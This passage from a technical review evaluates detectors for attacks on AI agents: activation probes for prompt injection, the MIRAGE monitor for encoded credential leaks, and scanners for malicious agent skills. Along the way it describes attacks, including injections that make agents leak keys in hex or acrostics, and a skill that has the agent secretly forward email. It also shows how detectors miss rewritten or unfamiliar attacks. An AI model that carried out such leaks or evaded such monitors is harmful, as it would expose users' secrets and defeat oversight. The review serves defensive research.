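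| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranks a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from pooling scores across datasets rather than from poor ranking within them. AUROC needs both malicious and harmless prompts, but after Fomin merged two related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only one kind. Fomin therefore pooled the scores of all 17 probes. If one probe tends to give lower scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even if each probe ranks prompts well.

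Accuracy also fell sharply on some individual datasets. On Mosscap, which contains attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% with training prompts from the same source and 79.4% without them. On the harmless emails in Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. The Enron drop may be partly due to the test design. Two of the attack datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, also contain emails, so leaving out Enron removes most of the harmless emails from the training data and makes the email format a better predictor of attacks.

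Fomin still found a 12.5-point gap in accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, so the single-class datasets do not cause the whole gap.

The losses also depend on the language model in ways that are hard to predict. Fomin's probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with Qwen3.5 2B. InjecAgent contains only attacks, all in a similar format with tool definitions and tool responses, so the 0% could be another case of a misplaced threshold. Checking whether the probe ranks these attacks above harmless prompts would require harmless prompts in the same format. A small change in where the probe reads the activations can also reduce detection. On LLMail, reading the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B four tokens later reduced it from 71.4% to 29.1%.

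Despite their poor transfer, the probes caught more hidden injections than Llama Guard did. With thresholds set to flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, they caught 60.4% of hidden injections in datasets they weren't trained on, while Llama Guard caught 27.4% at the same false-alarm rate. Llama Guard caught far more of the plain harmful requests, 97.4% compared with 63.9% for the probes.

### Dataset identity and coefficient retention

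To find out what the probes might be using instead of harm, Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. Given the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% with input from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation vector as a long list of features, few of them active at once and each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. The dataset is therefore easy to identify from the activations, although some of that is unavoidable, since a collection of emails and a collection of password questions have different subjects.

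Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depends on one dataset. If w(j) is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all datasets, and w(j, −i) is its weight in a probe trained without dataset i, the feature's coefficient retention is

r(j) = minimum over i of w(j, −i) / w(j).

In this invented example with three datasets, one feature responds to demands to ignore rules and another to the word "password".

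| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| "Password" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the "password" feature's weight comes from dataset B. Fomin classifies features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, including those whose weight changes sign. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) with Gemma 3 27B. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts for Llama from 14% to 56%.

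Some shortcuts are hard to spot without this measure. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single mixed dataset was left out.

Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but not whether the feature detects that dataset's attacks or only its style. Mosscap, for example, accounts for six of Llama's shortcuts and contains nearly all the password attacks in the benchmark. Even a feature that correctly recognised password attacks would lose its weight without Mosscap, because hardly any examples would remain to train it.

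A stronger reason for caution is that removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe in Fomin's experiment barely changed the mean AUROC on unseen mixed datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the gap, removing them should have narrowed it. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the loss and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The representation has 131,072 features, and many may carry similar information to the 14 removed. The result therefore rules out a few removable features as the cause of the gap, but not a broader dependence on dataset identity.

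### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven existing methods for making classifiers rely less on the source of their data, six with Llama 3.1 8B and one with Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the change in overall accuracy on unseen datasets.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training a network to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
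| Giving prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap, although Fomin notes that the search for good settings was not exhaustive. The overall figures also don't show large changes on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points.

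When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, accuracy hardly changed (−0.02 points on average), so the dataset directions must contain something useful for detecting attacks. About 9.2% of the size of the probe's weight vector lay within the dataset directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. This overlap between dataset identity and harm could explain why removing the dataset directions makes the probe worse at detecting harm.

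The benchmark's composition makes some overlap inevitable. About 61% of its prompts come from datasets with only one class, where the dataset determines the label. For these prompts, removing all information about the dataset from a representation would also remove all information about the label. Methods that hide dataset identity would be more likely to work if each dataset contained both attacks and harmless prompts in the same format.

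### Probes that report better transfer

Several studies from 2026 report probes that transfer well, but most of them hold out less than a whole dataset. In *BASIS*, for example, the 2026 study of attention probes trained them on one of six injection types and tested them on the other five. The log-loss, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This is an easier test than a new source of data because the data surrounding the injections stays the same. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) likewise reports only a small drop in performance for a jailbreak detector, but it tested the detector on unfamiliar attack goals rather than on an unseen dataset.

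*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an agent has just read an injection. The probes were trained on data from the AgentDojo benchmark but also worked on data from outside it, and the gap between training and held-out performance narrowed as the training set grew. More varied training data may well help, but a good score on held-out data does not by itself show that a probe detects injections.

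Kale and Vishwanath used the same training method on AgentDojo and compared the probes with a classifier given only seven numbers, four about position in the conversation and three about text lengths. On the standard test in familiar applications, the classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores. The harmless cases in that test come from other moments of attacked runs, so position and length help predict the label.

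They then compared each attack with the same moment of a run without the injection. The AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the probes' median AUROC was 0.87 in familiar applications. The probes therefore detected part of the injection, but at the default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the injection-free moments. Training with matched harmless examples reduced this false alarm rate to 17% and raised the AUROC to 0.98. In new applications, it reduced false alarms from 70% to 6% but raised the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.92.

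David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, held out whole datasets. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the input, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. The monitoring system discards the instruction before the model answers, so the instruction doesn't affect the answer. They compared an instruction that named the classes "malicious" and "benign" with one that called them "A" and "B".

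The table shows averages over nine datasets with malicious prompts, each scored against the same pool of harmless prompts.

| Language model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, A/B | AUROC, malicious/benign | Detection at 1% false alarms, no instruction | Detection, A/B | Detection, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
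| Gemma 4 12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking even when the classes had meaningless names (A and B), so the improvement can't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold. With Llama, the A/B version raised AUROC by nearly four points but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate than the probe without an instruction.

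David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harm itself or that they close the gap between familiar and unseen datasets. All their prompts are in chat format, so it is unclear whether the method helps with tool observations. The averages again hide some weak results. On Mosscap, even with the classes named, the probe caught 31.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate with Llama, but only 3.8% with Gemma and 0.5% with Qwen.

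## Detecting encoded data leaks from a model's internal activations

In the distributed backdoor, encrypted text reached the agents through their tools, but an attacker can also get an agent to do the encoding. Agents often have passwords or API keys in their context, and an attacker may use a prompt injection to make the agent include one in a reply. A filter that searches the output for strings that look like keys will miss a key that the agent has written in hexadecimal or hidden in the first letters of a poem. A classifier trained on such output may do better, but perhaps only while attackers use encodings similar to those in its training data.

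MIRAGE, a monitor from June 2026, applies a probe to a model's activations as the model writes. Its developers argue that a model does similar internal work whichever encoding it uses, so a probe could recognise that the model is encoding something even when the encoding is new. Probes for malicious prompts often fail on unseen datasets, so this claim needs to be tested on unseen encodings.

### Training on eight encodings and testing on the ninth

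The developers used nine encodings. Some, such as a Caesar cipher or hexadecimal notation, transform the characters. Others hide the data in fluent prose, for example in word lengths, a chain of synonyms or a paraphrased story. For each encoding, they generated 100 to 200 examples from a fixed template. The harmless prompts are requests to answer a question, and the others are requests to encode a string and append it.

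The probe is a logistic regression on activations from the last quarter of the model's layers, averaged over the response. The developers adapt Fomin's method for testing probes on unseen datasets. In each round, they hold out one encoding instead of a dataset, train the probe on the other eight, and test it on the one held out.

The mean AUROC over the nine rounds was between 0.975 and 1.000 for the eight language models tested. Mistral-7B had the lowest mean, and its weak results all came from encodings that hide data in prose: 0.892 for synonym chains, 0.873 for acrostics and 0.762 for narrative paraphrase. Its other six results were at least 0.998. (The nine published values for Mistral average 0.947, not 0.975, so one of the two must be wrong.)

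Each test used a new encoding but reused the template. Every positive example includes an instruction to append something in an unusual form, and no negative example does. A probe could therefore pass by recognising any such instruction, without recognising encoding. If every example included an instruction to append a string, and only the positive ones required it to be encoded, the test would separate these two explanations.

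The probe raised no alarms on 300 mathematics problems, so it doesn't respond to every demanding task. The developers also subtracted the average difference between leaking and harmless activations while Qwen-7B was writing, to test whether this disrupted encoding. At one strength, the model encoded 7 of 10 strings correctly instead of all 10, and its six harmless answers remained coherent. At twice that strength, it still encoded 7 of 10, but only two of the six harmless answers were coherent. This is weak evidence that the model uses the subtracted direction specifically for encoding.

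### What the text alone reveals

The developers compared the probe on Qwen-7B with detectors that use only the output. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The last text-based detector in the table is a probe trained on the activations Qwen-7B produces when it processes the finished response.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC for one encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.518 | – |
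| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-7B reading the response | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| MIRAGE | 0.997 | 0.983 |

In a separate comparison, a classifier using six surface statistics, including character entropy and the shares of digits, capitals and special characters, reached an AUROC of 0.816. MIRAGE reached 0.9965 on the same samples. Surface features therefore carry much of the information needed to detect a leak, but not all of it.

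The developers conclude that the rest of the signal lies in the process of writing. Their best evidence is the gap between MIRAGE and Qwen-7B reading the response, which was still 9.4 points after they matched the chat format. But in the original format, almost all of the gap came from one encoding. Without the 0.084, the reader's other eight results average

(9 × 0.890 − 0.084) / 8 = 0.991.

A score of 0.084 means that the reader ranked encoded responses below harmless ones in 92% of pairs. The text therefore contained a signal that separated the two, but the reader had learned the wrong direction for this encoding. DeBERTa's 0.295 is a milder case of the same failure.

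There is also a technical reason to doubt the conclusion. Apart from rounding, a transformer produces the same activations when it writes a text as when it reads that text back after the same prompt. The gap must therefore have another cause, most likely that the text baseline was given the response without the prompt. The prompt contained the instruction to encode, and activations during writing can carry information about that instruction. A fairer baseline would include the prompt.

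### A perfect score from the last token

An agent can also have a tool, such as a Python interpreter, do the encoding, so the model itself may write no encoded text. To cover this case, MIRAGE has a second channel that reads the activations at the last token of the input, before the model starts to write.

The developers first tested the idea with 20 malicious and 20 harmless requests to use a tool. They trained a separate probe at each layer of Qwen-7B, and every probe had an AUROC of 1.000, even at the embedding layer. That layer only looks up a vector for each token and has no information about the rest of the prompt, so the probe there could only be separating the two groups by their final tokens. The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the harmless ones in 5, with no overlap.

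They therefore repeated the test with matched prompts. One version put the same kind of credentials block in every prompt, another gave every prompt the same final sentence, and a third did both.

| Prompts | AUROC, embedding layer | Mean AUROC, 28 deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credentials in all prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same final sentence | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Both changes | 0.500 | 0.977 |
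| Original, labels shuffled | 0.487 | 0.510 |

When the prompts' final sentences were matched, detection from the embedding layer fell to chance, so its earlier success came entirely from the last token. Detection from the deeper layers must have relied on something else. This could be the model's plan to hand over the encoding or the subject of the request, since the harmless prompts ask for ordinary computations. The control matched how the prompts ended and whether they contained credentials, but not the rest of their wording. Running a word-count classifier on the matched prompts would show how well the remaining wording alone distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts.

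### From controlled prompts to agents

A more realistic test used prompt-injection templates from other researchers and eight encodings, some not used in training. It compared 1,266 injection attempts with 1,050 harmless responses. AUROC was 0.969 for Qwen-7B, 0.942 for a smaller Qwen model and 0.928 for Mistral-7B. On the Qwen-7B data, the share of digits in the output alone gave an AUROC of 0.874, so this test contains a strong surface cue.

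For Qwen-14B, the AUROC was only 0.640, largely because the model refused most of the attacks. Failed attacks still count as attacks here, so a detector's score falls when it doesn't flag them, even though no leak occurred. The study of distributed backdoors counted failed attacks as safe. The probe separated all 35 responses in which Qwen-14B did encode a credential from the harmless responses.

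The last test was a set of 126 scenarios for a Qwen-7B agent with five tools and credentials in its system prompt. Of these, 81 were attacks and 45 were harmless tasks, 15 of which involved legitimate encoding. The first channel averages the probe's output p over each group of five consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

burst score = max over t of [p(t) + p(t−1) + p(t−2) + p(t−3) + p(t−4)] / 5.

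This channel caught 31 attacks, the model refused another 27, and the remaining 23 got past the probe. The AUROC was 0.677 for the first channel, 0.913 for the second, and 0.918 for both together. The headline result of 0.918 therefore comes almost entirely from activations at the end of the input, before the agent has encoded anything.

Unlike the first channel, the second raises the alarm when the probe's score is low, because the average score was 0.62 on harmless tasks and 0.11 on attacks. The developers had not predicted that attacks would score lower, and noticed it in the results. Their explanation is that a model about to delegate the encoding does little of the work itself. But only 43 of the 81 attacks asked the agent to delegate, and the second channel caught 60 at its chosen threshold. The explanation therefore doesn't cover at least 17 of the attacks it caught, in which the model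 was supposed to do the encoding itself.

Differences in how the prompts end may also have contributed here. The matched control covered the earlier 40 prompts, not these 126, and deeper layers still carry information about the last token. To check whether they had fitted the method of combining channels to the results, the developers chose it on half of the scenarios and tested it on the other half, where the mean AUROC was 0.913. This makes overfitting by the combination unlikely, but both halves come from the same source. The developers wrote 50 of the scenarios and had a language model write the other 76 to their specification. A 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to about two of the 45 harmless tasks.

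The developers also tried to defeat the monitor and report hardly any successes, but they limit this finding to the methods they tried and do not present it as a guarantee.

### Harmless requests to encode something

A detector that flagged every encoded text would catch all encoded leaks, but it would also interrupt a programmer who wants an image converted to base64. A test therefore needs to include harmless requests for encoding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why, though it studied refusals by language models rather than detectors. When 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests were written in look-alike characters from other alphabets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of each. In plain text, the model had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. If the test had included only harmful requests, the rise from 92% to 99% would have looked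 like an improvement in safety.

MIRAGE includes this kind of test, running the first channel on 46 harmless scenarios, such as explaining base64, writing an acrostic poem or using an encoding library in a program.

| Model | Mean AUROC on unseen encodings | Harmless encoding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.000 | 100% |

Phi-3.5 had a perfect score in the leave-one-encoding-out test but failed completely here. The first test compared encoding with ordinary answers, so the probe could score well without distinguishing a leak from a lesson about base64. The probe flagged none of 1,489 ordinary responses without encoding, but that result depended on two steps that rescale the activations. Omitting either step raised the false-alarm rate to between 83% and 97% on a separate set of ordinary questions and on coding and mathematics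 tasks.

The 0% for Qwen-7B comes from only 46 scenarios, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In a smaller test with the same threshold of 0.307, even harmless tasks had average burst scores well above the threshold: 0.72 for five explanations of encodings and 0.76 for five constrained writing tasks, compared with 0.81 for five malicious leaks. After the developers adjusted the threshold using 20 harmless examples of this kind, the probe caught at least 80% of leaks but flagged about 20% of the harmless tasks. The two results may differ because the tasks required different amounts of encoding, since a model can explain base64 without encoding anything.

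The burst score may contribute to false alarms because a single group of five tokens can trigger it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in probes for dangerous chemistry and biology requests, where a few technical terms could set off an alarm. He, Sel and colleagues instead trained a probe to average its eight highest-scoring windows and to give more even scores on harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 35.55% more attacks, in relative terms, than a strong earlier probe. MIRAGE's developers did not test such a rule on harmless encoding tasks.

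### What depends on the host model

MIRAGE's developers attribute the differences in false alarms to the model whose activations the probe reads. They think Phi-3.5 represents harmless and malicious encoding in the same region, so no linear probe can separate them. Their evidence is a plot of the activations along a few main directions, where the two groups overlap. But the groups may still differ in other directions, which a probe trained on both could use. A misplaced threshold could also produce a 100% false-alarm rate. For Mistral-7B, adding 200 explanations of encodings to the calibration data reduced false alarms from 18.8% to below 5%, so some of its false alarms came from a misplaced threshold.

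A probe can only detect meaning that the host model has decoded. He et al. tested a probe for harmful requests on text written in five ciphers. With a version of Llama 3.1 that could not read the ciphers, the AUROC was about 0.60. After the model had learned them, the same probe, without retraining, reached up to 0.9885, compared with 0.999 on plain text. Probe results are therefore hard to transfer, because a model's ability to read an encoding can change when a developer updates the model.

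*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a probe for harmful content that was tested on ciphers absent from its training data. On Llama 3.1 70B, it was 96.8% and 99.3% accurate on two new ciphers from families in its training data, and 99.5% accurate on one from a new family. A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data helped greatly. However, all the enciphered test prompts were harmful, so a probe that flagged any enciphered text would have scored 100%. The result therefore cannot show that the probe recognised harm in the enciphered text. Adding harmless enciphered prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, would test this.

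Zhang and colleagues also found that the results of such a test would depend on the host model. The four models they tested refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful encoded requests, but between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones. They then put plain text into the template that normally announces an encoded message. Two of the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones mainly because of the template, and a third mainly because of the altered characters. MIRAGE's training prompts also have a fixed template, and a similar control could show how much its probe depends on it.

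### Detecting access to credentials before any output

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, avoid the question of how encoded output looks by checking for access to credentials before the model writes anything. Both also worked on MIRAGE, so this is not independent evidence, but the method is different. For each of eight late layers, it measures how far the activations at the end of the prompt lie from their usual values:

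D = √( Σ [z(j) − μ(j)]² / σ(j)² ).

Here z(j) is one of the layer's activation values, and μ(j) and σ(j) are its mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless prompts. For example, three values that lie 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means give a distance of 3. A small neural network, trained on harmless and credential-seeking prompts, turns the eight distances into a score.

Chauhan and Revankar kept ten ways of disguising a leak out of the training data. They include base64, hexadecimal, look-alike characters, paraphrase, reversed order, and leaking a secret in small pieces over several turns. The probe's F1 remained stable across these disguises, while detectors that read the output did worse on several. The table gives the overall results for Qwen-7B on held-out prompts.

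| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate text match | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

This stability is less surprising than it would be for a detector of encoded text, because the probe takes its measurement before the model encodes anything, and a new encoding changes only part of the request. The comparison also favours the probe, because it can use the attacker's instructions while the other detectors read only the generated text. In a separate evaluation on a mix of public prompt-injection benchmarks, the probe caught 88% of attacks, again with 1.5% false alarms.

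Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results and warn that AUROC values this high call for careful checks for leaks between training and test data. The setup requires knowing where the credentials are in the prompt, and they did not test whether a probe works on another model. The method also does not cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool as arguments, although agents often use credentials this way.

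The distance D also discards the direction of a deviation. An unusual but legitimate request could be as far from the average as an attack, and the probe could then distinguish them only by the pattern across the eight layers. The 1,000 harmless test prompts contained ordinary tool requests and retrieved text without secrets. Legitimate tasks that require the agent to encode a credential, such as preparing a login header for a web service, would be a harder test.

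## Scanners for malicious agent skills

The detectors discussed so far check a prompt, a trace or a model's activations, so they can act only once an agent is running, whereas skill scanners work earlier. An agent skill is a package that an agent installs to learn a task, such as editing presentations or sending email. It contains a file of written instructions, usually called SKILL.md, and often helper scripts. The agent follows the instructions as part of its normal work, and the scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Users download most skills from public registries, where anyone can publish one.

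Both a skill's instructions (SKILL.md) and its scripts can carry an attack. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker control of the user's computer, and an email skill whose instructions told the agent to copy every message to an outside address and never mention it. Of the 632 harmful elements they found in 157 malicious skills, 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts.

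### Patterns and language-model judges

The simplest scanners compare a skill's files with a fixed list of patterns. Some patterns are regular expressions, which describe strings of text. Others are rules for YARA, a tool that lets malware researchers combine several strings or byte sequences into one condition.

The 14 patterns that Liu and colleagues used show which cues such rules depend on. The patterns for scripts include code that looks up passwords or API keys, requests that send data to an outside server, commands that download a program and immediately run it, and encoded text that a script decodes and executes. The patterns for SKILL.md include hidden comments and orders to override the user's instructions.

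Most of these cues also occur in legitimate skills. A weather skill has to read its API key and send it to the weather service, and many harmless tools are installed with a single download command. A pattern can show that a skill sends a key somewhere, but not whether the user would want it to. An attacker may also be able to get the same effect with code that matches no pattern.

The other main kind of scanner asks a language model whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose, still without running the files. Skill Vetter works this way. Cisco's Skill Scanner and Nvidia's SkillSpector match patterns and can also use a language model.

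### Scores on ordinary skills

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. For the pattern scanners, they used separate skills to choose a threshold, the number of alerts needed to flag a skill. The threshold was 1 for Cisco's scanner, 6 for Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 11 for YARA.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Harmless flagged (of 60) | F1 |
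|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| *Flagging every skill (calculated)* | 80 | 60 | 0.73 |

Only Cisco's pattern scanner had a higher F1 than a rule that flags everything. The YARA rules raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. A few harmless skills with hundreds of alerts account for much of that difference, since the medians were almost the same (55 and 54.5). The number of alerts may mainly reflect how much text and code a skill contains.

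Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse in both respects. However, the model was the small Qwen3 8B, so the result is only weak evidence of how stronger judges would perform.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which a package's general style was a weaker clue to whether it was malicious. They took 10 malicious skills from a registry and made 81 more by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. Their 50 harmless test cases came from the same pool of popular skills. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, flagged none of the 91 malicious packages. Zhuang and colleagues think this is because the engines look for known files, addresses and byte patterns, whereas these attacks were part of the skills' ordinary instructions.

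Two existing scanners that use language models caught 44 and 50 of the 91 attacks, with three and four false alarms respectively. A judge that Zhuang and colleagues built on GPT-5.4-mini caught 80, with two false alarms. They based its prompt partly on their own analysis of likely attacks and also wrote most of the test attacks, so the judge might do less well on attacks written by other people.

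*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested Cisco's scanner. Its results without a language model vary widely.

| Study | Test data | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MaliciousSkillBench | 6% | 1% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | AgentTrap | 29% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 45% | 13% |
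| Li and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | 79% | 30% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Mixed sources | 91% | 55% |

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate rise together from row to row, much as they would for a single detector with a gradually lowered threshold. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, all five rows correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The samples and settings also differ. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts of high or critical severity and gave the scanner only SKILL.md, so rules for separate scripts had nothing to match. Neither the 91% nor the 6% therefore shows whether the scanner is good or useless.

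### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Wang and colleagues built MaliciousSkillBench by combining public datasets and removing duplicates, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They trained simple classifiers on the words in SKILL.md. The table shows the best classifier's results, including its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over both classes).

| Test skills | Macro-F1 | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
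|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.932 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Malicious skills built on unfamiliar templates | 0.916 | 94.6% | 8.7% |
| Three datasets absent from training | 0.665 | 95.6% | 62.4% |

On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier still caught nearly all attacks but also flagged most harmless skills. The threshold was part of the problem, but the classifier also became worse at ranking attacks above harmless skills, with AUROC falling from 0.986 to 0.809.

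The likely cause is a lack of variety in the harmless training data. With the three datasets held out, about 97% of the remaining harmless skills came from one source, SkillTrustBench, while the malicious ones came from many. The classifier could therefore do well by learning what SkillTrustBench's harmless skills look like and treating everything else as malicious.

Some of the malicious skills contained stock phrases left over from how researchers had generated them. Wang and colleagues deleted seven kinds of these phrases from 1,771 skills and retrained the classifiers. On the unfamiliar datasets, the best classifier's macro-F1 was 0.662 and its false-alarm rate was unchanged. Those phrases alone therefore did not cause the failure, although other words from the same sources may have taken their place. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills reduced the false-alarm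 rate to 43.3%, so the shortage of harmless examples was part of the cause.

Existing scanners did no better on the three datasets. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector without its language model caught none, though both flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. SkillFortify flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones. All three scanners were again given only SKILL.md.

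### Rewritten code with the same behaviour

Unlike the tests above, Li and colleagues' test used four sets of malicious skills that existing tools had rewritten to look different but do the same harm. Packed programs have long posed the same problem for antivirus software. The scanners were kept fixed. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of malicious skills flagged, then the percentage of harmless skills flagged. SkillSentry, in the last row, is Li and colleagues' own system.

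| Scanner | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench | Rewritten A | Rewritten B | Rewritten C | Rewritten D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 82 / 28 | 47 / 21 | 0 / 27 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 26 | 100 / 80 |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 91 / 45 | 53 / 21 | 33 / 34 | 49 / 33 | 25 / 35 | 100 / 93 |
| Cisco | 79 / 30 | 45 / 13 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Cisco with data-flow analysis | 81 / 37 | 52 / 18 | 0 / 9 | 4 / 11 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
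| Cisco with a language model | 97 / 54 | 96 / 39 | 70 / 8 | 76 / 20 | 98 / 20 | 28 / 28 |
| Skill Vetter on Hermes | 97 / 43 | 98 / 9 | 2 / 14 | 22 / 32 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 0 |
| Skill Vetter on OpenClaw | 98 / 49 | 99 / 4 | 3 / 14 | 22 / 31 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 0 |
| SkillSentry | 96 / 4 | 95 / 2 | 98 / 7 | 100 / 18 | 100 / 8 | 76 / 0 |

Cisco's pattern scanner caught none of the rewritten skills, as might be expected of fixed patterns. Skill Vetter uses a language model to make its decisions, but it failed almost as badly. It caught at least 97% of the malicious skills on both ordinary benchmarks, but between 0% and 22% after rewriting. Cisco's scanner with a language model still caught most of the attacks in sets A to C. A language model can therefore help a scanner recognise the same behaviour in a different form, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

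SkillSpector caught every attack in set D, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless skills without a language model and 93% with one. Its F1 without the model was 71%, compared with 67% for flagging every skill in the set. The paper's average F1 of 80.07% for the strongest existing scanners includes this score, because it uses the best scanner on each of the four sets. The best single scanner, Cisco with a language model, averaged 71.2%.

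Li and colleagues don't report how the scanners did on the same skills before rewriting, so we can't tell how much of the fall in detection comes from the rewriting. The ordinary benchmarks contain different malicious and harmless skills. Cisco's pattern scanner also raised fewer false alarms on the new sets, which suggests that the samples differ in more than the rewriting. These other differences could explain part of the fall in detection, but they are unlikely to explain all of Skill Vetter's fall from 97% or more to almost nothing.

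SkillSentry's results are better evidence that the rewritten skills were still harmful. It flags a skill as unsafe only if it detects that a harmful effect has occurred, and it flagged 98% to 100% of the malicious skills in sets A to C.

### Running a task with and without the skill

SkillSentry classifies a skill by what it does in a test. A language model first reads the skill's description and works out which files, operations and destinations the task requires. It then searches the package for behaviour that might go beyond these requirements, and for the conditions that would trigger that behaviour. SkillSentry then builds two simulated environments. One contains only what the task needs, and the other also contains a decoy, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't require.

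An agent carries out the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it, for a total of four runs. If E(skill) is the set of completed effects with the skill, E(none) the set without it, and C the set of effects that the task requires, the system looks for effects in

E(skill) \ (E(none) ∪ C).

These are effects that appear only with the skill and that the task does not need. The run without the skill is used to rule out unexpected things that agents sometimes do by themselves. A remaining effect counts as a violation only if it also matches specific content in the package.

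In one example, according to a skill's description, its clean-up script would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter accepted this. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the agent had the skill.

SkillSentry flagged 2% to 4% of the harmless skills on the two ordinary benchmarks that include them, while most other scanners flagged far more. But the better version of Skill Vetter had a higher F1 on MalSkillBench (0.974 compared with 0.964 for SkillSentry). When attacks were added to harmless skills, SkillSpector with a language model also had a higher F1 than SkillSentry (0.896 compared with 0.863), although it flagged 29% of harmless skills and SkillSentry only 4%.

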